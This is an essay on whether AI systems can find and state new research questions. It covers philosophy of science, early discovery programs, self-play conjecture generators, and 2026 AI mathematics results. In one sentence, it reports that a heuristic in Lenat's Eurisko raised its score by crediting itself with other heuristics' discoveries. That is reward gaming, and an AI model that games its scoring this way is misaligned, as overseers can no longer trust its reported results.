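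In a b-predicament, the person cannot conceive of the correct answer, whether or not they realise it. Urbain Le Verrier was in one in the 19th century when he tried to explain a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. He thought an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury, so he had a plausible answer and was not in a p-predicament. But the correct answer was general relativity, which Le Verrier could not have conceived of and Einstein completed only in 1915.

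Both predicaments concern questions that people can already state, but a new answer can make further questions possible. Once physicists had general relativity, they could ask how fast ripples in spacetime travel, a question that would have meant nothing to Le Verrier. Wilholt therefore expects questions with no plausible answer to be especially rewarding for researchers.

Researchers do not always pursue the problems they can state. Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light can produce an electric current in certain materials, and nobody knew why. Physicists lost interest after about two years. Wilholt suggests that scientists avoid even deep questions when no available method seems reasonably likely to succeed. So a problem can remain unsolved because researchers think it is out of reach, which is easy to mistake for being unable to state it.

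### Thomas Kuhn on paradigms

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. The paradigm gives them a way to choose problems that they can assume have solutions, and they dismiss other problems as metaphysical, as another discipline's business or as not worth the time. Kuhn compared this "normal science" to solving puzzles.

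Wilholt illustrates how strong the restriction can be with the question of what force keeps the planets in their orbits. An Aristotelian physicist believed that heavenly bodies moved in circles by nature, so he saw nothing for a force to explain. He arguably also lacked the required concept of force. Paying more attention would not have been enough to make him ask the question, though it would have been enough for the question about the mayfly's legs.

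Changing the paradigm can also remove questions. Chemists in the 18th century believed that metals contained a substance called phlogiston, and they used it to explain why metals resemble one another. When Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry replaced this theory, chemists lost that explanation and largely stopped asking the question. The number of questions people can state may therefore fall in some areas as it rises in others.

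If new questions need new concepts, and scientists look for new concepts only to answer questions, it is hard to see how a scientific revolution could start. Wilholt's solution is that researchers pursue a question in the old terms and find that it breaks down. Galileo asked what happens when two falling bodies of different weights become connected in mid-air. If heavier bodies fall faster, the lighter one should slow the heavier one down. But together they weigh more than either does alone, so they should also fall faster than either would alone. This contradiction, which can be found without any new concepts, shows that something is wrong with the idea that speed depends on weight.

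Niels Bohr started from a similar conflict. Classical physics predicted that the electron in a hydrogen atom would radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus. Physicists could ask in classical terms why it doesn't, but Bohr's answer required a new concept, that the electron can have only certain energies. They could then ask which jumps between those energies produce which colours of light. So a missing concept doesn't rule out progress, as long as a question that can already be stated leads to it.

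### Kyle Stanford on unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this proves little if the true theory is one they haven't thought of. *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (Konstantinou, 2022) traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

Suppose physicists give each of three theories a probability of 30 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then excludes two of the three. If the result fits the third theory and the unconceived ones equally well, the third theory's probability rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 per cent, and that of the unconceived theories rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Someone who had left the unconceived theories out of the calculation would call the surviving theory certain.

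Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this happens regularly. As Votsis summarises the argument in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they held. Stanford relies on the history of biology, especially theories of heredity, as *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* notes. Charles Darwin thought that every part of the body sends out particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

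*A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* objects that nobody has precisely defined which unconceived alternatives are relevant. A definition is needed because one can always invent a trivial variant of a theory, and overlooking such variants is no failure. Other critics say that past scientists missed their successors' theories because of particular circumstances, so scientists today need not be missing theories too. Sample, in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, responds by asking what scientists have a duty to consider in their role.

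Stanford's argument is about answers that scientists have missed, but it also gives a reason to expect that they have missed questions. Nobody could ask where on a chromosome a particular gene lies before they had the idea of a gene. If today's scientists also overlook good theories, they probably can't state the questions those theories would raise. The argument doesn't show how many such questions there are or whether humans could learn to ask them.

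### Herbert Simon on ill-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asks whether a computer needs special abilities to work on a problem that lacks a clear definition. A fully well-structured problem has a mechanical test for solutions and a defined set of possible states and moves. The solver can express everything it learns in these terms, its model of the outside world is accurate, and the work takes only a practicable amount of computation.

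Simon argues that hardly any real problem meets these conditions. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can fail to meet them, although a computer can check the proof. A mathematician may borrow an idea from another proof or reason about the formal system from outside, and nobody listed those moves in advance. Finding a proof can therefore be an ill-structured problem even when the open problem is stated precisely in Lean.

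An architect designing a house starts with the client's budget and the number of rooms, but has no complete list of possible materials or shapes and no definite test of a good design. The architect splits the work into smaller tasks, such as designing the heating system, which bring to mind known requirements, such as an indoor temperature of 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Each small task is fairly well structured, even though the whole is not. Simon concludes that a computer could do the same with an ordinary problem solver and a large memory that supplies new goals and constraints as they become relevant.

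*The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) supports Simon's claim, made more than 40 years earlier, that the same principles apply to all problems, though they apply differently as problems become less structured.

Simon's explanation is convincing for questions that people could assemble from concepts they already have, but less so for questions that need a new concept, because an architect can only recall what is already in memory. Simon partly acknowledges this difficulty when he says that a problem solver tends to fit new information into the paradigms it already has, which helps it understand the information but also preserves the existing way of stating the problem. He still expects that no fundamentally new mechanism is needed. His examples of designing a house and a battleship don't establish this, because neither required anyone to invent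 a concept like force or gene.

### Why a list of every possible statement is not enough

A computer can list the statements of a formal language so that each one eventually appears, including those no human has thought of. The language has a finite set of symbols, so the computer can generate every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, discarding strings that break the rules of grammar. One could argue that every problem expressible in the language has therefore already been formulated, at least in principle.

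In practice the list is far too long. With 100 symbols there are 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, strings of length 60. A computer that had produced a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would not have finished those of length 18. Generating only grammatical statements would help, but their number also grows exponentially with length.

The list also doesn't show which statements are worth asking about. A program that picked out the provable ones wouldn't show this either, because if P is a theorem, then so is "P or Q" for any statement Q, which gives endlessly many valid but worthless results. Erdős's contribution in 1946 was to choose one question about distances from countless possible ones.

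Definitions are in principle abbreviations, but they raise a further difficulty because replacing them with their full meanings can make a statement extremely long. If each new concept uses the previous one twice, a statement with 40 layers of definitions contains 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, copies of the lowest concept when written out. Real mathematics can produce even longer expressions. In 2002 the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that a definition of the number 1 once used by a group of French mathematicians writing under the name Bourbaki takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols without abbreviations.

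OpenAI's 7/8 result about the zeta function has a short statement in Lean only because the library already defines the function. The list of statements in the language of set theory also includes this one, written out without that definition, but nobody who came across it there would recognise it. To make it short, someone has to choose a good definition, and there are about as many possible definitions as there are statements.

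Finally, the language may be too limited to state the problem. *In what ways can we can fail to answer a question?* lists undefinability as an obstacle. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. One needs a richer language to ask which sentences those are. Similarly, a language that describes only the positions and weights of objects cannot express anything about electric charge.

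### Colin McGinn's case for closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind may be closed to a property that humans can grasp. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

McGinn assumes that some property of the brain explains consciousness and considers how we might find it. Introspection makes us aware of our experiences but not of how they depend on the brain. When we observe the brain, we find only things located in space, such as cells and currents, and none of these seems to explain experience. McGinn says we can't infer the property from those observations either, because the concepts we introduce to explain physical data resemble the data, so an explanation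 of brain activity will only refer to more physical things. He concludes that consciousness has a natural explanation that we can't understand.

The last step of McGinn's argument is the weakest. Physicists began with observations of everyday objects and arrived at curved spacetime and quantum states, which don't resemble anything we perceive. McGinn could reply that these are still physical concepts, but he would then need to explain why no physical concept could explain experience, which is much of what he set out to prove.

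Another objection, from Daniel Dennett, is that monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons because they can't even understand questions about them, whereas humans do understand the question about consciousness. This doesn't refute McGinn, since one can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. But it means his main example is not an unformulated problem. If he is right, humans are in a permanent b-predicament about consciousness. Establishing whether there are also questions that humans could never understand requires a separate argument.

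### David Deutsch's case for universal understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He builds on the result that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. He believes the laws of physics let such a computer simulate any physical process, including the thinking of a more intelligent being. Human brains can also carry out any computation if they have help with storage. A more intelligent being would then differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could make up for both with machines.

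He adds that claiming part of nature can never be explained is no better than appealing to the supernatural, because it would excuse any claim about that part. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but McGinn says only that some natural explanations are beyond humans, not that they don't exist.

The main gap in Deutsch's argument is the move from computing to understanding. A person could follow every step of a program with pencil and paper without knowing what the program is about. Suppose a dog's brain could also run any program given enough memory. Then dogs fail to understand prime numbers because they lack the right program, and Deutsch has to show that the human program has no such limits. The record of human science is evidence that we can understand a wide range of things, but it includes only what we have understood.

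Even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand in principle, people have limited time. At ten seconds a line, reading the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann proof would take roughly 47,000 hours, or 24 working years. If a question needed as many lines of definitions, humans could understand it in principle, but almost nobody could ever learn to ask it. In practice, this kind of limit matters more than an absolute one, and neither philosopher's argument rules it out.

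### Which of these could an experiment test?

The easiest case to test is a question that nobody has thought to ask. Experimenters can give a person or an AI system the existing literature, ask for new questions, and have experts judge them without knowing where they came from. Experts can misjudge a question's value, so it also helps to check later whether researchers took it up.

Missing concepts are harder to study, but an experiment is still possible. One could give a solver only the mathematics of 1850 and see whether it extends Euler's function and formulates a question about the zeros. The test would be contaminated if the solver had seen the later work. The solver might also invent a different concept that is just as good, so a fairer measure would be whether the new definition makes old problems easier to solve or lets people state useful questions much more briefly.

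When a problem cannot yet be formulated because data are missing, an experiment can test only part of the work of formulating it. No solver could have deduced from the measurements available in 1900 how mercury behaves at 4.2 kelvin. But it could have proposed measuring resistance at lower temperatures, and we can test whether an AI makes such proposals. We can also give the AI the measurements from 1911 and see whether it notices the sudden drop in resistance and asks about it.

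An experiment can't prove that a question is beyond every human mind. Even if a thousand people failed to understand it, the next might succeed and refute the claim. Experimenters could at most show that people don't understand the question within a given time and with given help.

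## Do AI systems already find and state new problems?

Programs have been stating new mathematical problems since the 1970s, and mathematicians have published proofs of some of them. The early programs built their statements from a small vocabulary that a programmer had chosen, and used simple rules to decide which to keep. Language models can draw on any vocabulary in their training data, but they still need a way to tell which new questions are worthwhile.

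### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly sets and operations on them, but no concept of number. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples and related concepts, and a score for how interesting it was. AM used about 250 rules of thumb, called heuristics, to fill the slots, create concepts and adjust the scores. It kept a list of possible tasks and always worked on the one with the highest priority.

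For example, AM arrived at prime numbers after building up numbers, multiplication and an operation that lists a number's divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result, so it looked at numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, a classical theorem. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AM judged its conjectures by its own principles and the examples it had collected, and did not try to prove them.

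After these early successes, AM found little more of interest. Lenat had written the heuristics with sets in mind, and they gave poor guidance about the concepts AM built later. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown added another explanation. AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a language whose structure is close to that of elementary mathematics. A small change to one definition therefore often produced another meaningful one, but most small changes to longer programs produce nonsense.

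Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change and score its own heuristics. It helped him design the fleets that won a national championship in a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982. He removed its poor ideas himself and claimed about 60 per cent of the credit. A loophole in the scoring let one heuristic get a high score by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

### Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

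Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston started Graffiti in the 1980s. It used a list of graph invariants, which are numbers one can calculate for any network of points and lines. Examples are the average distance between two points and the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. Graffiti combined invariants into conjectured inequalities, tested each one on a stored collection of graphs, and rejected any that failed for even one graph.

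Many inequalities pass this test but are uninformative. Fajtlowicz therefore had Graffiti keep a new one only if, for at least one stored graph, it gave a sharper bound than every conjecture already on the list. When somebody refuted a conjecture, the counterexample could be added to the stored graphs to rule out similar false conjectures.

One of Graffiti's conjectures is that the average distance is never greater than the independence number. In a chain of four points, the six pairs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps apart, so the average distance is about 1.67, which is less than the independence number of 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture for all connected graphs in 1988, and other mathematicians wrote papers about further conjectures from the list. Graffiti is still one of the clearest cases of people working on conjectures that a program generated.

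The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. Its vocabulary is limited to simple expressions containing the constant and to continued fractions whose terms follow a polynomial rule. One of the formulas it found is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

If one stops at the 7, this gives 2.71833, and e is 2.71828.

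The program calculates large numbers of expressions and continued fractions separately and looks for values that agree. Suppose it has a million of each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. That makes 10¹² pairs, of which about 100 will agree to ten decimal places by chance. The program recalculates the matches to many more places, which removes nearly all the coincidences. The remaining matches are still conjectures, but mathematicians have proved several of them.

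Neither program could produce a question outside its vocabulary. Graffiti could compare two invariants in a way nobody had thought of, but Fajtlowicz had to add any new invariant himself.

### Models that set their own exercises

Developers also have models pose problems for use in training. A model that learns by trial and error learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because no attempt earns a reward, and very little from one it always solves. Useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time, so they have to get harder as it improves.

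Poesia and colleagues built a system called Minimo that starts with only the axioms of a subject and an untrained model. At each step the model can choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement, so even random choices usually produce a valid conjecture. The model then searches for a proof. A conjecture counts as hard if the model finds a proof to which it gives a low probability. Minimo trains the model to state conjectures that are hard but provable within its search budget. Failed searches often prove other statements along the way, and the model also learns from these proofs as if those statements had been the goal. The model got better at proving theorems in logic, arithmetic and group theory, including theorems it had not trained on from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game.

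Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) applies the same idea to a model already trained on mathematics. In one role, the conjecturer, the model generates statements related to theorems already proved, and it is rewarded for those the prover can prove only occasionally. Dong and Ma report that their system proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in a large Lean collection, compared with 13.2 per cent for the best earlier method, which trained on a fixed list of problems.

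However, the conjecturer's choices tend to get worse. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that they cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems are diverse. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) represent theorems as points in a network that links those with similar meanings. They show that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that wanders from proved theorems to their neighbours can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But a long list of theorems may contain none of interest, and Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to counter the drift towards artificially complex statements.

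Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this drift in long training runs and changed the reward to stop it. Let s be the share of attempts that solve a new problem, and let g be a score from 0 to 1 that another copy of the model, the Guide, gives it. The reward is

(1 − s) × g

except that problems nobody solves, and the easiest 30 per cent of each batch, earn nothing. The Guide gives high scores to problems that are cleanly stated and relevant to a target problem the model has not yet solved. Suppose the model solves a convoluted problem once in eight attempts and the Guide scores it 0.2. Its reward is 7/8 × 0.2, or about 0.18. A clean problem that the model solves four times in eight, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.45.

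Without the Guide, over 80 per cent of the conclusions eventually took the form "A or B", the same easy way to make new theorems that makes a list of all possible statements useless. With the Guide, a small model trained for 200 rounds solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would eventually solve 7 per cent more of the problems than ordinary training on the targets alone.

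The Guide's standards came partly from the researchers, who read the problems generated during a long test run, noted what was wrong with them and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give lower scores to problems with those flaws. The target problems were also all at school or undergraduate level. The results are good evidence that a model can state new problems that help it learn, but those problems may not interest mathematicians.

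### Can a model tell which statements matter?

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried to predict which theorems mathematicians single out. The study used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and counted a theorem as singled out if contributors listed it among a file's main results, if it appeared on a list of important theorems, or if it had a name. Gangloff combined simple measurements, such as the lengths of a theorem's statement, its proof and the chain of earlier results behind it. Given one singled-out theorem and one ordinary theorem from the same field, the measurements ranked the singled-out one higher 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model given only the statements did so 76 to 81 per cent of the time, and combining it with the measurements gave 81 to 87 per cent.

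The people who made these selections mostly agreed on what matters. One set of weights for the measurements kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for each kind of selection, and using separate weights for each field of mathematics did not help.

All these theorems already had proofs, though, and much of the information came from the proofs. A newly stated conjecture has no proof to measure. In about 20,000 research papers, measurements of the statement alone picked out the results that authors had put in their introductions only 53 per cent of the time. The language model did so 67 per cent of the time.

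The hardest part of posing a problem may be choosing between similar versions. Gangloff had a language model write weaker, more general or more specialised variants of 1,467 important results, then used measurements to try to identify the version people had chosen. Without clues from the surrounding text, this method was right in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. This small advantage mostly disappeared with kinds of variant not in the training set.

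Definitions were also difficult to rank. The measurements ranked main definitions above ordinary ones 61 per cent of the time, and the language model did so 55 per cent of the time. Ranking definitions by their use in later results was more accurate, at 68 per cent. A system that invents a concept will therefore often have to wait to find out whether the concept is any good, which AM did not do. Gangloff's main language models date from 2024, so current ones may judge better, but they can't observe a definition's future use either.

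*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models rated competition problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings for interest correlated with people's at about 0.7 to 0.9. But the reasoning models ranked the problems in nearly the same order for interest as for difficulty, while people often distinguished between the two. A system that used such a model to choose research questions might pick hard ones over interesting ones.

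Mishra and colleagues also had three models write 90 competition problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty people, who did not know where the problems came from, gave each model's problems an average rating between 59 and 63 out of 100. The models' own judgments of these new problems agreed poorly with people's. The highest correlation was 0.34, which was not statistically significant with so few problems. A program that both writes and selects its questions needs to judge this kind of material.

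### Tests of research ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had specialists in language processing review research proposals without knowing whether a human expert or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the models' proposals more novel than the experts'. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models' proposals were less feasible and less varied, and that language models do not reliably evaluate their own ideas.

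The apparent advantage disappeared in a follow-up that Si and two colleagues published in 2025. They assigned proposals at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell much more for the models' ideas than for the human ideas. Reviewers can therefore overrate an idea when they see only the proposal. The models were from 2024, but the same design could be used to test current systems.

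Carrying out a model's ideas takes a lot of work, so several newer tests compare them with papers that people later wrote. In *Priced Guidance* (2026), a model has to reconstruct a paper it cannot see. It writes eight complete versions of the idea, each with a problem, a contribution and a mechanism, and gives each a probability. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains models to predict the proposal that followed a set of earlier papers. The examples of reasoning used for training come from a model that has the finished proposal but must write as though it did not. These examples therefore show a smoother path from the old papers to the new question than any researcher had at the time.

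*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) uses a related rubric that scores conjectures for novelty, precision, plausibility and relevance. Many conjectures that differ greatly from the expected theorem but are not clearly bad receive half marks. This is sensible for grading at scale, but it scores a conjecture that is better than the expected one much like a doubtful one. Such a test can show that a model produces conjectures people were about to make, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model can produce ones they would have missed.

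*SGHA* (2026) starts one step earlier, with gaps that a model finds in research papers. The model fills in a form that turns each gap into a precise problem with variables, assumptions and a criterion for success. If a term is too ambiguous to formalise, the model writes on the form what a person must define. If the model can't produce a usable form after one retry, the program marks the problem as needing a human definition.

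### Large Discovery Models

In August 2026 Yu and colleagues proposed a design for searches in which every test is expensive. A language model suggests candidates, such as molecules or programs. A statistical model then predicts how well each would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two numbers to decide which candidate to test. One common rule adds them. If candidate A has a predicted score of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and B has 8 with an uncertainty of 4, the totals are 11 and 12, so the system tests B first. The result updates the statistical model, which guides the next round of suggestions.

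Yu and colleagues tried the design on three tasks:

- On a task that improves the training of a small neural network, it reduced the network's prediction error 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on earlier results.
- Its antibody designs had an average binding energy 18.2 per cent lower (lower is better) than the language model's after 200 tests.
- For molecules that have to meet several goals at once, a combined measure of the best compromises was 62 per cent higher than for the language model alone and 63 per cent higher than for a standard statistical search.

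Yu and colleagues use the word "discovery" only for steps that let a search reach candidates it could not previously express or model. They call these candidates unknown unknowns. The candidates are new answers to the same question, because people decide beforehand what counts as a good antibody or molecule. The paper excludes discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the objective or the way to evaluate a result, so it does not cover unformulated problems.

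### Who chooses the questions now?

The economist Joshua Gans compares mathematics with writing a letter. Someone decides what letter to write, ChatGPT writes it, and someone takes responsibility for sending it. Gans (2026) writes in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* that mathematicians had supplied the conjectures for OpenAI's October release, the company's agents wrote the proofs, and trained people still had to confirm that the proofs answered the right questions. When OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" in September 2026, it likewise said that people still set the research priorities at its own laboratory.

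Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to spend more of their effort on judgement, vision and understanding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in a letter that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions, and that more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes Tao as saying that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. It also reports that eight Chinese institutions have formed an alliance whose aims include AI that generates conjectures.

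The division Gans describes is good evidence of how laboratories use AI. It is weak evidence of what AI can do, because a model told to solve a given problem is unlikely to propose a better one, even if it could.

Gans doubts that the first part of the work will stay as it is. He thinks mathematicians prove conjectures in advance so that the results are ready when someone needs them. If AI can produce a proof on demand, people could wait to ask until they have a practical problem. This would work for questions the user can already state, but it would not have helped anyone ask about the zeros of Riemann's function before Riemann extended it. Curiosity also leads mathematicians to many questions that no user has asked.

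Posing problems and solving them also overlap. A long proof depends on lemmas, intermediate statements that, as Litt says, are often harder to find than to prove. If a single agent did produce most of the October proofs from a single prompt, it must have stated many lemmas nobody had given it. Such a lemma is a new question in existing terms, but it is easier to judge than a research question because a lemma is useful if it helps complete the proof.

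Solving a problem can also suggest new ones. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI model's disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. People saw where else to try the method and took only a week to adapt it to another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

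In April 2026, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University were working on a topic they had chosen in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. After extensive computer searches, AI conjectured a general pattern, proved it and helped translate the proof into Lean, according to *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, by the mathematician Trefor Bazett.

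### Unasked questions, new data and new concepts

The evidence is strongest for questions that people could have stated but hadn't. Graffiti's conjectures led to papers by mathematicians who had no part in the program, and the Ramsey pattern was useful enough to include in a research paper. The evidence from current language models is weaker. They can easily produce new statements, but few people have followed them up, and the best tests of the models' judgement were done on old ones.

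Anthropic's enzyme search is the most relevant case for questions that need new data, because an agent noticed DNA repeats that nobody had specifically asked it to look for. But the data were already public, and if Mestre is right, the agent only drew attention to a question that others were already asking.

The evidence that AI systems form new concepts is weaker still. AM defined prime numbers without having them in its starting vocabulary, but Lenat knew what primes were and had written the heuristics that led to them. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026). Most of the year's major results came after that, but The Algorithmic Bridge reports that in August, after announcing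 Astra's ten solutions, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Brown had good reason to present the model favourably, which makes his admission somewhat more credible.

In November, Gangloff still described that year's AI results as work within a largely fixed conceptual framework. The Riemann proof came later that month. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two Millennium problems with claimed solutions that year, but people had stated both long before. No definition by a language model appears to have come into general use among mathematicians. A useful one may exist in the millions of lines of Lean, but nobody could tell until people found it and started using it.

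None of this evidence concerns questions beyond human understanding. Chung could prove Graffiti's conjecture because she understood it, and the researchers could improve the Guide because they recognised bad problems.

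## Could future models work on questions that humans cannot state, and how would we know?

People may be unable to state some questions only because nobody has found the right concepts yet. If an AI stated one of these questions, people might understand it within a day or a year. There may also be questions that people could never understand, however patiently an AI explained them. It is plausible that AI will find questions of the first kind. Whether it could find any of the second kind is much more speculative, as is how anyone would know if it had.

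### Surprises, cheap exploration and long theories

Most forecasters and mathematicians underestimated what AI would solve in 2026, so confident claims about what it will never do deserve some suspicion. But the surprise was how soon AI answered questions that people had already written down.

Physics shows the same pattern. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests and found real physics errors in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32 to 94.4 per cent, though the higher score allows four attempts and covers only the 54 problems that passed the check. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He adds that interesting physics starts earlier, when someone finds something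 confusing and builds a model to explain it.

Cheaper solving is a better reason for optimism, because it makes vague ideas affordable to explore. Suppose that a model invents questions and explores each for $100, that an expert spends $50 worth of time judging each result, and that one question in 1,000 turns out to be interesting. An interesting question then costs

($100 + $50) × 1,000 = $150,000

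If computing gets five times cheaper in each of three model generations, exploration costs 80 cents. The price of an interesting question falls only to $50,800, because the expert still has to look at everything.

If a program read the results first and passed one in 100 to the expert, including half of the interesting ones, each interesting question would cost $2,600: $1,600 for the model to explore 2,000 questions and $1,000 for the expert to judge 20. Nobody seems to have a program that good. Gangloff's language model picked out the results that authors put in their introductions 67 per cent of the time. If its scores follow a bell curve, a program of that quality would pass on only about 4 per cent of the interesting questions, and each would cost roughly $30,000. How many interesting questions cheap computing can find therefore depends heavily on how well programs can judge the results.

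A system that builds long theories may also need to invent concepts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long argument it has to name intermediate ideas and reuse them, and some of those ideas may be new to mathematicians. However, good concepts become less necessary as tokens get cheaper, because if the budget covers 17 million lines of Lean, there is little reason to look for a definition that would reduce them to 17,000.

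So far, people have led the work when AI has helped to build a theory. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a preprint on quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. He claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinities. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the project used about 400 million tokens, which would cost at most $20,000 at Astra's price for output. OpenAI provided the computing. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory is correct, it addresses a problem that physicists stated long ago.

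### Thomas Wolf's good students

*The Einstein AI model* (2025), by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that great scientists are not simply better versions of good students. Wolf was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but during his doctorate he found that he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to invent anything that wasn't in a book or to question what he had learned. AI developers train and test their models on questions with known answers, the kind he was good at, so he expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a data centre full of Einsteins. His examples of real breakthroughs are Copernicus putting the sun at the centre, Einstein assuming that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and biologists using CRISPR to edit genes.

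Part of this argument is out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but in 2026 a model disproved Erdős's distance conjecture with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. That result also contradicted Erdős, so a model need not defer to experts when a checker rewards it for being right.

Wolf's examples also make revolutions look more sudden than they were. Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre about 1,800 years before Copernicus, so a model trained on everything written before 1543 could have learned the idea from its training data. Biologists did not show that CRISPR defends bacteria until 2007, five years before they turned it into a cutting tool.

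Wolf's main point, that models do not ask new questions, has held up better. A physics result from early 2026 is a partial counterexample. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had sometimes presumed that one kind of gluon amplitude, a quantity that gives the probability of an outcome, could not exist. Andrew Strominger of Harvard was stuck on a conjecture about gluons and worked on it with GPT-5.2 and an in-house system that could reason for 12 hours at a time. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he briefly felt he was "working with a creative person", but that this was "all psychological". The models helped him look past a common assumption, but he brought the conjecture to them.

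According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models can't invent a cause for which no description exists yet. He accepts that they can derive consequences from rules, find patterns in data and choose the best of several known explanations. But models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and in Einstein's time Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. The one known exception was the drift in Mercury's orbit, and a system trained to reduce errors would have added a planet to explain it, as Le Verrier did.

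But a system could search for contradictions between theories as well as for wrong predictions. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity lets no influence travel faster than light. A system could have worked on this contradiction before anyone made a new measurement. Zahavy could fairly reply that noticing a contradiction is much easier than finding the idea that removes it.

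### Can a machine learn taste?

Although computers can check proofs, no program can reliably judge whether a question is worth asking. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, but that the physicist Suvrat Raju still thinks current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying. In another experiment, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude propose ideas in high-energy physics, pick one and draft a paper together. The models finished in hours, but people needed weeks to check the draft.

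Human taste isn't easy to verify either. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) points out that researchers judge one another's work partly by its beauty and by whether the topic is in fashion. Scientists learn these judgements from teachers, referees and what becomes of their own ideas, and a model could learn from the same record. It would then probably also learn the fashions, and so might reject a question unlike anything people have valued before.

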